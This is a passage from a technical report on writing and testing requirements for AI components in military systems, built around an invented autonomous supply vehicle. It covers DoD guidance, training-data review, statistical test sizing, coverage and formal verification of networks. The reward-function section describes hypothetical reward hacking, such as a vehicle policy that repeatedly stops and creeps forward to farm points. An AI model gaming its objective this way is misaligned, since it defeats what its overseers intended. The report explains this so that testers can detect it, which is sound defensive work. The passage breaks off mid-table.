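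Some of the guidebook's judgments do not fit the supply vehicle well. At the time, the joint requirements process had a mandatory performance parameter for force protection, which includes protecting personnel whom the system itself might harm. The department considered AI unlikely to much affect how this parameter flows down into lower-level requirements. But SYS-12 protects people from the vehicle, and its derived requirements trace directly to the neural network.

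The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025), which "is not a directive", says that engineers can usually write workable requirements for hardware, power and communications, but often not for autonomous behavior. Its example is a robot arm that has to avoid objects while it picks up a tool. Engineers without experience in autonomy may write that the arm shall not contact objects and also that it shall grasp the tool, which is itself an object. If they try to fix this with a list of objects to avoid, the list will omit things that later appear in the workspace. Or they may delete every detailed requirement as untestable, which leaves the designer with too little guidance.

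To avoid both outcomes, the department recommends stating what the system should do, and specifying how only when the method is itself a requirement. Engineers should define which decisions belong to the autonomous system, use measurable goals where possible, and record the operating constraints they have assumed. They should also define the boundary between the autonomy and any runtime assurance, meaning a simpler, verified monitor that switches to a safe fallback when needed. For the vehicle, the team could state that the detector decides whether a person is present, that the brake controller decides how to respond to lost messages, and that the calculation assumes dry gravel. With that last assumption on record, the team would have known that the calculation did not cover wet clay. They would still lack a specification for the detector itself.

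The September guidebook also recommends assurance cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe or fit for a stated use. It lists traceability, described as "clear links between requirements, design, and evidence", as one of their benefits. The guidebook's example diagram comes from the templates by Bloomfield and colleagues, who listed unclear traceability to machine learning as one reason to doubt such an argument. A team can use an assurance case to record and answer that doubt, but the case does not itself establish the traceability.

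The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2024) announced four test frameworks in May 2024, covering the model itself, its integration into a system, its use by people, and its performance in operations. Manual 5000.101 makes the office responsible for policy on the definitions of requirements and testability for AI-enabled systems, to put the department's ethical principles for AI into practice. The office, and not only the testers, could therefore set a general rule on what counts as an acceptable requirement for a learned component.

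### Checking the training data

In conventional software, a reviewer can check the code against the requirement. The February guidebook proposes something similar for a network's training, validation and test data, which would go through the verification, validation and accreditation that the department already uses for simulations.

- **Verification** checks whether the data are technically suitable: correctly labeled, consistently formatted, sufficient in number, and free from deliberate tampering.
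- **Validation** checks whether the data suit the mission: whether they cover the intended conditions, represent them in realistic proportions, and label everything that matters.
- **Accreditation** is official approval for a particular use, by whichever authority the military service or agency designates.

Training images in which nearly everyone wears a high-visibility vest could pass verification if every person is correctly marked, but they should fail validation because soldiers and villagers on a supply track mostly wear other clothes. A reviewer can find this problem by counting vests, without understanding the network's weights. Such a check gives DET-1 something useful to link to, though good data do not guarantee a good network.

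The legal basis for this extension is open to dispute. The guidebook derives the duty from DoD Instruction 5000.61, on modeling and simulation, which covers models and associated data that support the department's decisions. But the guidebook warns elsewhere that "model" means something different in machine learning than in simulation, and Manual 5000.101 cites the same instruction only for simulations. The manual separately requires a data validation plan, so a program can't ignore the quality of its data, but a contractor could argue that the images don't need formal accreditation. A program that wants them accredited should put that requirement in the contract.

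### "Traceable" has a second meaning

In 2020 the Department of Defense adopted principles under which its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Under the definition of "traceable" that the department repeats in the manual, relevant personnel should have an appropriate understanding of the technology, its development and its operation. Its methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation should also be transparent and auditable. This definition differs from the usual engineering meaning of the word and doesn't mention requirements.

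The vehicle program could satisfy this principle without linking DET-1 to anything. The contractor would document how it collected the images and trained the network, open those records to auditors, and make sure operators know where the detector works poorly. The brake controller has a complete row of links, but it might still fail the principle if none of the soldiers who operate the vehicle knew what it does when it no longer receives stop messages.

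The two meanings of traceability require some of the same records. The Department of Defense connects them when, to support the ethical principle, it recommends model cards for "tracing model performance from requirements to output". A model card for the detector might list requirement DET-1 beside a detection rate of 98%. This links the requirement to a result and makes the result easier to audit, but it leaves out the design in between.

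Turning the principles into requirements is also hard. The February guidebook says that metrics for them are not well established, but operational testers must still consider the principles, and the test strategy must show alignment with them. A program could easily report that its detector is "traceable" because it is well documented, and a systems engineer on another program could take this to mean that every requirement is linked to the design.

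### A test of the guidance on an invented program

Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examined whether a program office could act on the guidance as written. They looked at the Software Acquisition Pathway, the department's main route for buying software, which has a planning phase and an execution phase. Because real programs take years and their records are hard to get, they invented two programs and worked through the planning documents each would require.

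One program, partly modeled on the Pentagon's Project Maven, combines camera images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator. It has to run in the field with poor communications. The other program uses conventional software to plan fuel-efficient flight routes from known data on aircraft, airspace and weather. If the guidance were vague for both, the cause would probably be the pathway's general reliance on local judgment, but if it were vague only for the targeting program, its use of AI would be the more likely cause.

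They divided the planning into five episodes and rated the guidance for each. "Explicit" meant that a policy or required document contained a direct mandate, an assigned role, a decision trigger or specific required content. "Partial" meant that relevant guidance existed but was too general to apply in a repeatable way, and "absent" that there was no meaningful guidance. The targeting program's ratings were as follows:

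| Episode | Rating | What the guidance supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and data rights | Partial | Protecting data and planning for the rights to use them | Required content on the data's origin, label quality, versions and use in retraining |
| Testing | Explicit | A test strategy, with CDAO guidance on AI | Bringing the AI guidance into the core testing rules |
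| Cybersecurity and traceability | Partial | Security throughout the system's life, and supply-chain checks | A record linking datasets, model, software and fielded configuration |
| Management after fielding | Partial | Monitoring and control of updates | How to detect declining performance, and when to retrain or seek new approval |
| Human oversight | Partial | Accountability and limits on use | A required planning document or review point |

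No episode was rated "absent". The same guidance was generally sufficient for the flight planner because its data already had owners and update schedules, and ordinary version control could record each release. This supports the view that the gaps come from AI rather than from the pathway as a whole.

The partial rating is for traceability in yet another sense. Lugo and Davis want to trace a fielded release back to the exact data, training settings, weights and software that produced it. Without a record of these, a program investigating a bad targeting recommendation might be unable to tell a code error from poisoned training data. From such a record, the vehicle team could learn which images and settings produced a given weights.bin, but not why the file meets DET-1.

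They found that a federal memorandum on AI purchasing, M-25-22, supports monitoring and testing after a contract award but sets no baseline for recognizing that conditions have changed. A program office could then treat a retrained model as an ordinary software update and skip the checks the model needs. To fix this, they propose a branch of the pathway for AI programs. Its planning documents would have to include an annex on training and evaluation data, triggers for retraining and renewed approval, and a chain of records linking data versions to model weights.

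One of the two researchers, who has worked in defense acquisition, made all the ratings, so there is no measure of whether another expert would agree. The study also covers only planning and has no evidence from real contracts. More seriously, its list of governing documents, dated November 2025, omits Manual 5000.101 and both developmental testing guidebooks, so some of the ratings are probably too low. The manual directly requires programs to document how they prepared their datasets, along with the datasets' quality and limits. It also requires criteria for new testing after fielding and timely detection of changes in the data. By the study's definitions, these mandates could move the rating for management after fielding toward "explicit", though each program still has to choose its own thresholds.

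Including the manual would probably not change the study's traceability rating. The manual requires test plans to identify changes through data and model versioning, but it does not require a single record connecting the dataset, the training settings, the weights and the fielded vehicle. The manual's absence from the study's list also supports the study's main complaint that the relevant rules are scattered across too many documents, because a program office working from the same list would have missed the most specific binding rules on testing AI.

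### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered a comprehensive reorganization of the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which had issued Manual 5000.101. In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (March 2026), the office promises to "reexamine and overhaul T&E policy, guidance, and manuals" with its partners, as part of a wider effort to buy weapons faster.

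DOT&E also wants to greatly reduce, or even eliminate, the separation between contractor, developmental and operational testing, and to use data from all three. For the vehicle, this could combine the detector's laboratory results and field trials as evidence, which would make its trace links more useful. It could also make the test set less independent. If contractors and military testers plan their trials together, someone still has to keep the withheld images from the people who train the network.

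The February guidebook is based on an old requirements process, the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System. The Joint Forces Requirement Process replaced it on January 15, 2026, according to the *Policies and Guides Change Log* from DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university. The guidebook's mandatory performance parameters come from the old system's manual, so a program can't copy those passages unchanged. The advice to treat AI as a design choice doesn't depend on either process.

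The pressure for speed also applies to AI. *How the 2026 DoD AI Policy Shifts Defense AI*, a summary by the hardware supplier Sealevel, describes the department's 2026 AI strategy as a shift from developing policy to rapid operational use. Faster releases would leave less time to repeat tests after each retraining.

The Department of War has made developmental testing rules binding for cybersecurity. Its manual *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), in force since February 25, 2026, assigns responsibilities and prescribes procedures. The guidebooks on AI and autonomous systems are not binding. In April 2026, the department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation* web page, from the office that produced both guidebooks, had no new announcements.

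As of June 2026, DAU listed no replacement for the February guidebook, but its log is incomplete, since it omits Manual 5000.101 and the September guidebook. DOT&E's overhaul is under way, so a program office that wants to cite the manual in a contract in December 2026 should first check the department's directives website for a newer version. If the office wants the optional mapping, the contract should require it and specify how detailed it must be.

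## What can be written down as a requirement on a learned component?

A contract can require a mapping between the detector's results and the program's requirements, but the mapping is of little use if the requirements are bad. PDS-1 (the software shall mark every person in the camera image) is a bad requirement because no detector achieves it and nobody can define "person" in pixels. The team can still specify a lot about the detector without that definition.

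Mattioli, Delaborde and colleagues (2022), in *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities*, list what a specification for a learned model should contain. Their list includes the operating domain, performance targets with tolerances, limits on the form of the output, and the expected response to disturbed inputs. Whatever the larger system requires of the model should lead to a requirement on the model, on its data, or on both. For the detector, the team might write:

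| Kind | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Interface and timing | DET-4: for each camera image, the detector shall send a time-stamped list of boxes, each with a score from 0 to 1, within 0.3 seconds. |
| Operating domain | DET-5: the detector shall meet DET-7 in daylight, on gravel or dirt tracks, at up to 20 km/h, with visibility of at least 50 meters. |
| Outside the domain | DET-6: the detector shall report itself unavailable within 1 second of visibility falling below 50 meters. |
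| Performance | DET-7: the detector shall report a standing person in the vehicle's path by a distance of 15 meters in at least 99.9% of encounters, shown with 95% confidence. |
| Named change in the input | DET-8: motion blur up to a stated strength shall lower the detection rate by no more than 0.5 percentage points. |
| Human-referenced | DET-9: frost on the lens shall not lower the detection rate unless it is thick enough to lower people's accuracy on the same images. |

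DET-4 is about as easy to trace as the brake controller's requirements. Ordinary code in run.py builds the list, so an engineer can read the relevant lines and time them on a bench. But a detector that sent an empty list for every image would still meet DET-4.

### Inside and outside the operating domain

DET-5 tells testers which conditions to stage and operators when not to rely on the detector, but the detector's failures may not occur near the written limits. The Department of Defense warns in its February 2025 guidebook that a learned model can produce unacceptable results at scattered points across the range, so test plans that estimate results between tested conditions tend to make the model look more predictable than it is.

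A written domain can also include things that nobody has tested. The guidebook describes a crash in which a Cruise self-driving car hit an articulated bus in San Francisco. Such buses are common there, so any reasonable description of the car's operating domain would have included them. An analysis of this crash and another Cruise accident found several failings, including too little testing across the domain's safety-critical features.

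DET-6 covers what happens when conditions get worse than DET-5 allows. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) describes a system, built only for simulation, that brakes a car for pedestrians on country roads. It has a network that recognizes pedestrians and a check that rejects camera images unlike anything in the training data. SMIRK assists a driver, so someone is still driving when the check rejects an image. The supply vehicle has no driver, so DET-6 needs a companion requirement for the vehicle to slow down or stop. It also needs a limit on false alarms, since a detector that always reported itself unavailable would satisfy DET-6. Even a good check would miss some failures. For example, a detector that relies on high-visibility vests may miss a person in an ordinary coat on a familiar track, and the check may not reject the image.

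### From stopping distance to a detection rate

The 15 meters in DET-7 come from the same stopping formula as DET-1, with new figures. Suppose the tracks are often damp, so the team can count on a deceleration of only 3 m/s², and a faster computer has cut the detector's time to 0.3 seconds. With 0.2 seconds for the brakes, the total delay is 0.5 seconds. At 20 km/h, or 5.56 m/s:

- Distance during the delay: 5.56 × 0.5 ≈ 2.8 m
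- Braking distance: 5.56² / (2 × 3) ≈ 5.1 m

The vehicle needs about 7.9 meters to stop. If the detector finds the person in an image taken at 15 meters, the vehicle can stop with about 7 meters to spare. At ten images per second, the detector could miss the person in 12 images in a row from that point and the vehicle would still stop in time.

The 99.9% needs a source too, and safety arguments often lack one. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, point to the templates by Bloomfield and colleagues, where one sample claim limits a vehicle to 89 crashes per million miles and another says that a network identifies traffic lights in 87% of images containing them. The templates don't show how the second figure affects the first. Salay and colleagues connect the two levels by multiplication:

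collision rate = (rate of risky situations) × (probability of a dangerous set of misses) × (probability that those misses cause a collision)

Suppose the supply vehicle meets a person in its path once every 10 km, and the program accepts one collision from missed detections per 10,000 km. If the team cautiously assumes that every dangerous set of misses ends in a collision, the detector may fail in at most one encounter in 1,000, which gives the 99.9% requirement. If the army later halves the acceptable collision rate, the team can follow the link and change the requirement to 99.95%.

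The 95% confidence means that a detector whose true rate is below 99.9% should have at most a 5% chance of passing the test. Meeting that limit takes thousands of encounters. Without the confidence clause, a contractor could stage ten encounters, succeed in all of them, and declare the requirement met.

### Who counts, and what is one encounter?

DET-7 covers only standing people. A crouching person is roughly half as tall, and height in the image is proportional to real height divided by distance. If detection depends only on image size, a detector that can just find a standing person at 15 meters may not find a crouching one until it is within 7.5 meters. The vehicle needs 7.9 meters to stop, so it could meet DET-7 and still hit a crouching person.

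The team also has to decide how much of a person behind a bush or parked truck must be visible before the requirement applies. Camouflage is another problem, and one that civilian carmakers rarely face, because many of the people near an army supply track wear clothing designed to make them hard to see.

The team can write further requirements for these cases without defining a person in pixels. Testers can stage conditions such as "crouching", "at least half the body visible from the camera" and "in issued camouflage" in a field and check each with a tape measure or a photograph. But each new requirement means more testing, and the list will still omit some people, such as a child or someone carrying a mattress.

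"Encounter" also needs a definition. In the case study by Salay and colleagues, a car in city traffic approaches a stopped car at up to 40 km/h, and a network processes laser scans ten times a second to detect obstacles. A tracking program keeps a record of each obstacle and drops it only after nine misses in a row. The researchers used physics and simulation to work out that losing the stopped car for five more scans could cause a crash, so they counted an approach as dangerous if it contained 14 or more misses in at most 55 scans. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies the same counts to a camera-based detector and treats a miss as hazardous only inside a marked region of the image.

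If p is the chance of a miss in one scan, the probability of a dangerous approach is at most

P = Σ C(55, k) pᵏ (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 14 to 55

where C(55, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 55 scans are misses. For p = 2%, the miss rate in TC-52, this gives about three chances in a trillion. But the formula assumes that the misses are independent. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that this depends on the cause: errors due to rain may be independent, while errors due to a car's reflective surface recur in scan after scan. If the network never detects 2% of cars because of their surfaces, the probability of a dangerous approach is at least 2%.

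The 98% from TC-52 could therefore come from an excellent detector or from one that completely misses one person in fifty. This is why DET-7 is based on encounters instead of images. It should also specify when an encounter begins and ends, and whether a person who steps off the track and returns ten seconds later counts once or twice.

### Named changes in the input

DET-8 avoids some of these definitions by comparing the detector's outputs with each other. The Department of Defense recommends a software testing method called metamorphic testing for cases where nobody can specify the right output. Testers change an input in a known way and check whether the output changes as it should. For example, if they flip an image left to right, the boxes should move to the mirrored positions, and if they add slight blur, like that from a camera shaking on a rough track, the boxes should stay where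 they were.

The tests are easy to run because a computer can alter thousands of stored images. But they cover only the changes someone thought of, and a detector that misses a person both before and after the change can pass. The "stated strength" is also hard to choose. If the team picks it so that the current detector passes, the requirement's only source is the design it is supposed to test.

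### Limits taken from human eyesight

For DET-9, the source is an experiment on people. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, propose that a change in an image that does not affect people's decisions should not affect a network's either. To apply this, they first needed a common scale for how much a change damages an image. Brightening improves a dark photograph and spoils a bright one, so the settings of the image-editing software won't do. They used an established measure called visual information fidelity (VIF), which estimates how much of the original picture's visual information survives:

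Δ = 1 − VIF

A change that people can't notice, or that improves the picture, counts as 0. A Δ near 1 means that almost nothing is left.

About 2,000 people recruited online then saw photographs for a fifth of a second each and chose between "car" and "not car". The researchers tested eight kinds of change, including frost, blur and noise, with 1,000 pairs of original and altered photographs for each and five people judging every image. They looked for the Δ at which people's accuracy fell significantly below their accuracy on the originals. For frost it was 0.84, so the requirement is that a network's accuracy on photographs with frost up to Δ = 0.84 shall be no lower than on the originals. A second kind of requirement covers consistency. For frost up to Δ = 0.91, the network should keep the answer it gave for the original about as often as it does when the change is barely visible. Checking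 this requires no image labels, so a program could use pictures straight from the field.

None of the 13 networks tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, partly because the test was very strict. ResNet50, a widely used network, scored 99.53% on clean photographs and 99.08% on noisy ones. To pass, it would have had to score about one percentage point higher on the noisy photographs than on the clean ones, because of the uncertainty in the estimate. That was impossible, since it would have required a score above 100%. A larger test would reduce the uncertainty, but a program would be wiser to allow a small loss, as DET-8 does. Other failures were more serious, such as one network's drop from 99.4% to 91.3% when the contrast changed.

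The requirement limits only the loss of accuracy. In an example from Hu and colleagues, a network passes even though it is right on only a third of the original images and a third of the altered ones, so DET-9 is useless without DET-7. The limits also depend on the images. For a second collection with much lower resolution, the frost limit for accuracy was 0.61 instead of 0.84, so the vehicle team would have to repeat the experiment with images from its own camera. That is feasible, since 5,000 viewings of a fifth of a second each take less than 17 minutes per kind of change. But the researchers tested only sorting images into cars and other things, which is simpler than finding people in a scene. The VIF scale also doesn't apply to changes of shape or position, so it can't be used to set a limit for crouching or half-hidden people.

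A larger experiment, *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024), compared 21 networks with 7,718 people over the full range of image damage. It used 14 kinds of change and 16 categories of object. None of the networks matched people's accuracy over the full range, although the best did better than people on extremely noisy images. The gap was widest for blur. Retraining a standard network with about 12,000 extra images raised its score on one type of blur from 0.57 to 0.77, where 1 means at least as accurate as people at every level of damage. All the networks date from early 2024 or before, so newer ones may have narrowed the gap.

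### "As well as a human"

The Department of Defense objects to comparative requirements such as "detects targets as well as humans". It is unclear whether such a requirement refers to average or peak performance, to the average human or the best one, or to how rarely the system does badly. Human performance varies, especially on the tasks that programs are likely to give to AI, and a model's performance also changes with small changes in the environment. So a contractor and a buyer could each run a fair comparison and get opposite results.

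The method of Hu and colleagues removes most of the ambiguity from DET-9, which looks like the kind of requirement the department warns against. The method fixes the task, the viewing time and the images, and it averages the results of many people to set a numerical limit. A tester can then check the requirement without human subjects, by comparing the same network's performance on frosted and clean images.

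The objection about rare bad performance still holds. A network can meet a limit on average accuracy while failing badly on a few images, and the department wants programs to measure average and worst-case performance separately. The choice of human baseline is also disputable. The researchers limited viewing to a fifth of a second to make the comparison with networks fair. A driver approaching someone on a track watches for several seconds and can probably recognize a person through thicker frost, so a limit based on glances may be too lenient for a safety requirement. The team could instead test army drivers with longer viewing times. Either way, it should link DET-9 to a record of who took part and how long they looked, because the limit depends on both.

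### Reward functions

Suppose a later version of the vehicle chooses its own speed and steering with a network trained by reinforcement learning. The trained network is a policy, meaning that it determines what to do in each situation. Nobody labels the right action for each moment, and often it becomes clear only at the end of a trip whether the choices were good. Engineers write a reward function instead, a formula that scores what the vehicle did, and training adjusts the weights to raise the score. For example:

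R = (meters traveled toward the destination) + 20 × (stops for a person) − 1,000 × (people struck)

This formula is the closest thing the policy has to a written specification. An engineer can read every term and link the last two to SYS-12. Unlike PDS-1, the formula gives a definite result in every case. But the result is a score, and the behavior that will earn the most points isn't written in the formula.

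On a 500-meter trip with one person on the track, the intended behavior earns 520 points. Training could instead produce a policy that stops, creeps forward 10 centimeters and stops again, until it has made 50 stops. If it then finishes the trip when the person walks away, it earns 1,500 points without striking anyone. The engineers would again have failed to define an encounter, this time in the formula. Raising the penalty for striking someone can also produce unwanted behavior. If the penalty is 1,000,000 points, a policy that would strike someone more often than about once in 2,000 trips scores better by staying parked.

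The Department of Defense calls this reward hacking, and compares it to an office that rewards workers for the number of forms they process and gets sloppy work. It considers detecting such behavior a key job of developmental testing and wants testers to look for it early. The department also says that all machine learning relies on some reward of this kind, which for the person detector is the loss function. But testers can also check the detector's answers one by one against labeled images, while they typically have no such record of right actions for the policy.

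The team can reduce the risk by writing requirements on results the reward function leaves out, such as a time limit for each delivery and a maximum number of stops per person, and testing the finished policy against them. It should also keep the reward function under the same change control as the requirements, with a recorded reason for each term. The department wants evaluators to check that the reward function matches the mission's priorities, which they can't do if the contractor keeps it secret. A program that needs the reward function, or an account of how the contractor arrived at it, has to negotiate for that in the contract.

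## How can a verification matrix record statistical evidence?

DET-7 requires a detection rate of at least 99.9% of encounters, shown with 95% confidence. The status column of the verification matrix has so far contained only "Met" or "Open". Suppose the team stages 3,000 encounters and the detector misses one person. The observed rate of 99.97% is above the required rate, but "Met" would be wrong. A detector with a true rate of only 99.85% would do at least this well about 6% of the time, so the test hasn't ruled out such a detector with 95% confidence. "Open" would be ambiguous, since it could also mean that nobody has run the test.

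A more useful entry would look like this:

| Field | Entry for DET-7 |
|---|---|
| Estimate | 99.97% (2,999 of 3,000 encounters) |
| Confidence bound | True rate at least 99.84%, with 95% confidence |
| Test set | Field series F-3, first use, with version 12 of weights.bin |
| Operating domain covered | Sun and overcast, dry gravel and dirt; no wet tracks |
| Known weak slices | People near the edge of the image: 59 of 60 reported, so the true rate there could be as low as 92% |
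| Status | Not yet shown, because the bound is below 99.9% |

The estimate is the rate observed in the test. The bound is the lowest true rate compatible with that result at the stated confidence, and DET-7 sets a limit on the bound.

### How many encounters are enough?

The simplest test plan allows no failures. Take a detector whose true success rate R is right at the limit. If encounters are independent, its chance of succeeding in n of them in a row is Rⁿ. The team wants a detector this weak to pass with a probability of at most 1 − C, where C is the confidence. Setting Rⁿ equal to 1 − C and taking logarithms gives the number of tests:

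n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R), rounded up

| Required success rate | Failure-free tests needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 59 |
| 0.99 | 299 |
| 0.999 | 2,995 |

The number of tests required is roughly 3 divided by the permitted failure rate, so a rate one-tenth as high requires ten times as many tests. If a crew can stage ten encounters an hour, testing DET-7 takes about 300 hours in the field.

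A plan that allows no failures can also reject detectors that meet the requirement. To have a 90% chance of getting through 2,995 encounters without a miss, a detector must miss no more than about one person in 28,000, which is far better than DET-7 requires. The team can allow one failure if it runs more tests. The chance of passing is then Rⁿ + n(1 − R)Rⁿ⁻¹, and the number of tests needed rises from 299 to 473, or from 2,995 to 4,742.

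The team has to choose the test plan before testing. Suppose it plans to stop after 2,995 encounters but, after one miss, continues to 4,742 and allows only that miss. A detector right at the limit would then pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

Setting a separate requirement for each combination of conditions multiplies the number of tests needed. For example, two kinds of light, two track surfaces and two postures make eight combinations. Showing a rate of 0.99 in each takes 8 × 299 = 2,392 failure-free tests. A detector with a true rate of 99.9% everywhere would pass them all only about 9% of the time. Allowing one miss in each combination raises the total to 3,784 tests and the chance of passing to about 50%.

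### When 299 images count as ten

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and represent the conditions of actual use. Frames from one video are not independent. If the detector finds a person in one frame, it will probably find the same person a tenth of a second later. Suppose the detector succeeds on all 299 frames taken from ten videos. In the extreme case where every frame of a video gives the same result, the team has run only ten trials, and ten successes support a rate of only 74%.

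Real videos fall somewhere in between, and statisticians use a correction for this:

effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of frames per video and ρ is the correlation between results within a video, from 0 for independent frames to 1 for identical results. TC-52 contained 5,000 images, of which the detector marked 4,900, or 98%. If the images were independent, the 95% lower confidence bound on the true rate would be 97.6%. If they came from 50 videos of 100 frames each, with ρ = 0.5, they would provide as much information as about 99 independent images. The estimate would still be 98%, but the lower bound would drop to about 94%.

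Counting encounters instead of frames solves only part of the problem. If five soldiers in the same uniform walk across the same track 600 times each, any trouble the component has with that uniform will affect all 3,000 encounters. The matrix should therefore record how many different people, places and days the test included. Representativeness is harder to quantify. If villagers near the real tracks carry firewood on their heads and nobody in the test does, more encounters of the same kind won't make the test representative.

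### Good averages and bad slices

Suppose that in 5% of encounters the person stands in deep shade. The detector finds only half of these people, but 98.4% of everyone else. Its overall success rate is

0.05 × 0.50 + 0.95 × 0.984 ≈ 0.96

In 1,000 encounters, the detector would miss about 40 people, 25 of them in the shade. A matrix that recorded only the average would show 96%, which looks respectable even though the detector finds only about half of the people in the shade.

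A random sample rarely contains enough of such a slice. Among 299 encounters, about 15 would be in deep shade, and even 15 successes would support a rate of only 82%. Testers can stage extra encounters in the shade, but they must then weight each slice's result by its share of real operations to get the overall rate, as in the calculation above. Those shares can change. If the army moves the vehicle to a forest where 30% of encounters are in deep shade, the same detector's overall rate falls to about 84%. The team can calculate this new rate only if the matrix lists each slice's result as well as the overall 96%.

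Teams also have to find the weak slices. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Seif, Sonanis and colleagues, 2024) describes an example system that detects people and vehicles in drone video. When its missing and incorrect detections were plotted by position in the image, most were near the edges. A similar weakness would be serious for the supply vehicle, because people who step onto the track from the side first appear near the edge of the image. Seif and colleagues add that the Department of Defense doesn't get the evidence contractors generate during development, because it is usually proprietary. They propose that contractors share summaries. A plot like this one could reveal a weak slice without the contractor having to hand over the images.

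Searching for weak slices produces false alarms too. If the team checks 40 slices at the usual 5% significance level, about two will look weak by chance. The team should confirm a suspected weakness with new images before listing it as known.

### Covering combinations of conditions

Some failures appear only when several conditions coincide. Testing every combination soon becomes impossible as conditions are added, so *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) aims instead for test cases that cover the essential scenarios in the operating domain. Combinatorial coverage is one way to measure this. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines it as the proportion of valid combinations of t conditions that appear in a dataset. Engineers first have to divide continuous conditions, such as brightness, into a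 few ranges.

For example, four scenes are enough to include every pair of values from the three conditions above:

| Scene | Light | Track | Posture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overcast | Dry | Standing |
| 2 | Overcast | Wet | Crouching |
| 3 | Low sun | Dry | Crouching |
| 4 | Low sun | Wet | Standing |

Engineers call such a list a covering array. The reduction in test scenes grows with the number of conditions. For the earlier example with 1,200 combinations of light, weather, surface and clothing, about 60 scenes can include every pair.

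According to *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019), empirical studies have found that testing two- to four-way combinations can reveal more than 90% of software failures. That figure is for software in general, so it may not hold for neural networks. The paper also warns that a fault may appear only under a larger combination of conditions. For example, the four scenes above omit a crouching person on a wet track in low sun, when glare from the puddles could hide them.

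A large dataset can cover few of the possible operating conditions. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, examined 1.97 million records from earlier simulations of an aircraft collision-avoidance system. They divided altitude difference, climb rate and time to closest approach into ranges, which gave 192,000 combinations. They then used the physics of flight to remove combinations in which the aircraft were moving apart or could not meet in the time available. The records covered 2,001 of the remaining 76,416 combinations, or 2.62%. The earlier simulations weren't designed for coverage. The method's main product is a list of the missing combinations, which engineers can turn into new tests.

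The coverage percentage depends heavily on what engineers leave out. Stefani and colleagues started with about 55 million combinations and removed most of them by ignoring the system's previous recommendation and holding the other aircraft's climb rate fixed. They count a combination as covered if it contains even one record, and they stress that this doesn't show the system behaves correctly there.

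The team needs different samples to measure coverage and to establish confidence. A covering array gives rare combinations as much weight as common ones, so the team can't use results from the array directly in the formula for n. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) finds that most existing work addresses whether test data are complete, and much less addresses whether they are representative. The matrix needs both a coverage figure and a success rate from a representative sample.

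### Test sets wear out

Every reuse of a test set makes the next result less trustworthy. Suppose a contractor submits 20 versions of a detector, each with a true success rate just below 0.99, for a test that requires 299 successes in a row. Each version has about a 5% chance of passing by luck. Even with fresh images each time, the chance that at least one version passes is about 64%. Reusing the same images makes a lucky pass less likely, because the versions tend to fail on the same images. But a contractor who learns which images cause the failures can train on similar ones and pass without improving the detector on other images.

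One remedy is to divide the permitted 5% chance of a false pass among the attempts. With 20 attempts, each test is allowed a 0.25% chance, which raises the number of images required from 299 to 597. This works only if the testers reveal nothing except that a version has failed. Withholding the images from the contractor, as Pentagon policy requires for some test data, makes that possible, but the testers still have to count the attempts, which is why the entry for DET-7 includes "first use".

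### Proof as a form of analysis

Formal verification is the strictest version of NASA's "analysis" method for a neural network. A program either proves that the network's output follows a stated rule for every input in a stated range, or finds an input that breaks the rule. The Department of Defense recommends formal methods to complement physical testing.

Researchers developed much of this field using ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. It recommends a weak or strong turn to either side, or no turn, based on the distance between two aircraft, their directions and speeds, and a few other quantities. Engineers had calculated the recommendations in advance and stored them in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft computers. *Reluplex* (2017) describes 45 small networks that approximate the table in less than 3 megabytes.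 These networks have a written reference, which the person detector lacks. An engineer can state a requirement as a range of distances, angles and speeds with the permitted recommendations, and link it to a proof.

Each network has 300 units that compute max(0, x), so each unit outputs either zero or its input sum. Once the case for every unit is fixed, the network reduces to linear equations, which are easy to solve. But 300 units allow about 10⁹⁰ combinations of cases, so the Reluplex program delayed choosing a unit's case for as long as possible. After it had fixed the cases for about a tenth of the units, the limits on the remaining units often determined theirs.

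In 2017, the researchers checked ten properties. One was that the networks never recommend "no turn" when another aircraft is directly ahead, which held for all 42 networks they checked. Another took about 110 hours to prove for 41 networks, and the program ran out of time on four more. A third, that "no turn" should never get the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower, failed on 35 networks. This behavior turned out to be acceptable because the networks strongly favor repeating their previous recommendation, so the trace link had exposed a badly chosen requirement.

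Tests alone could not have given these answers. Earlier certification work on the system used 1.5 million simulated encounters. By the formula above, even that many encounters without a failure would only show that the failure rate is below about two in a million, and only for encounters like the simulated ones.

The same checks are now routine. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three programs each settled all 186 ACAS Xu checks within 116 seconds per check, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for 47. The best programs start from the permitted range of inputs and calculate limits for every unit, layer by layer. For example, if a unit computes max(0, 2x − 1) and x lies between 0.6 and 0.8, its output lies between 0.2 and 0.6. If the limits on the final output rule out a violation, the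 proof is done. Otherwise the program splits the problem into smaller cases and tries again.

Networks that process images are harder, and the rules are weaker:

| Network | Rule | Best result |
|---|---|---|
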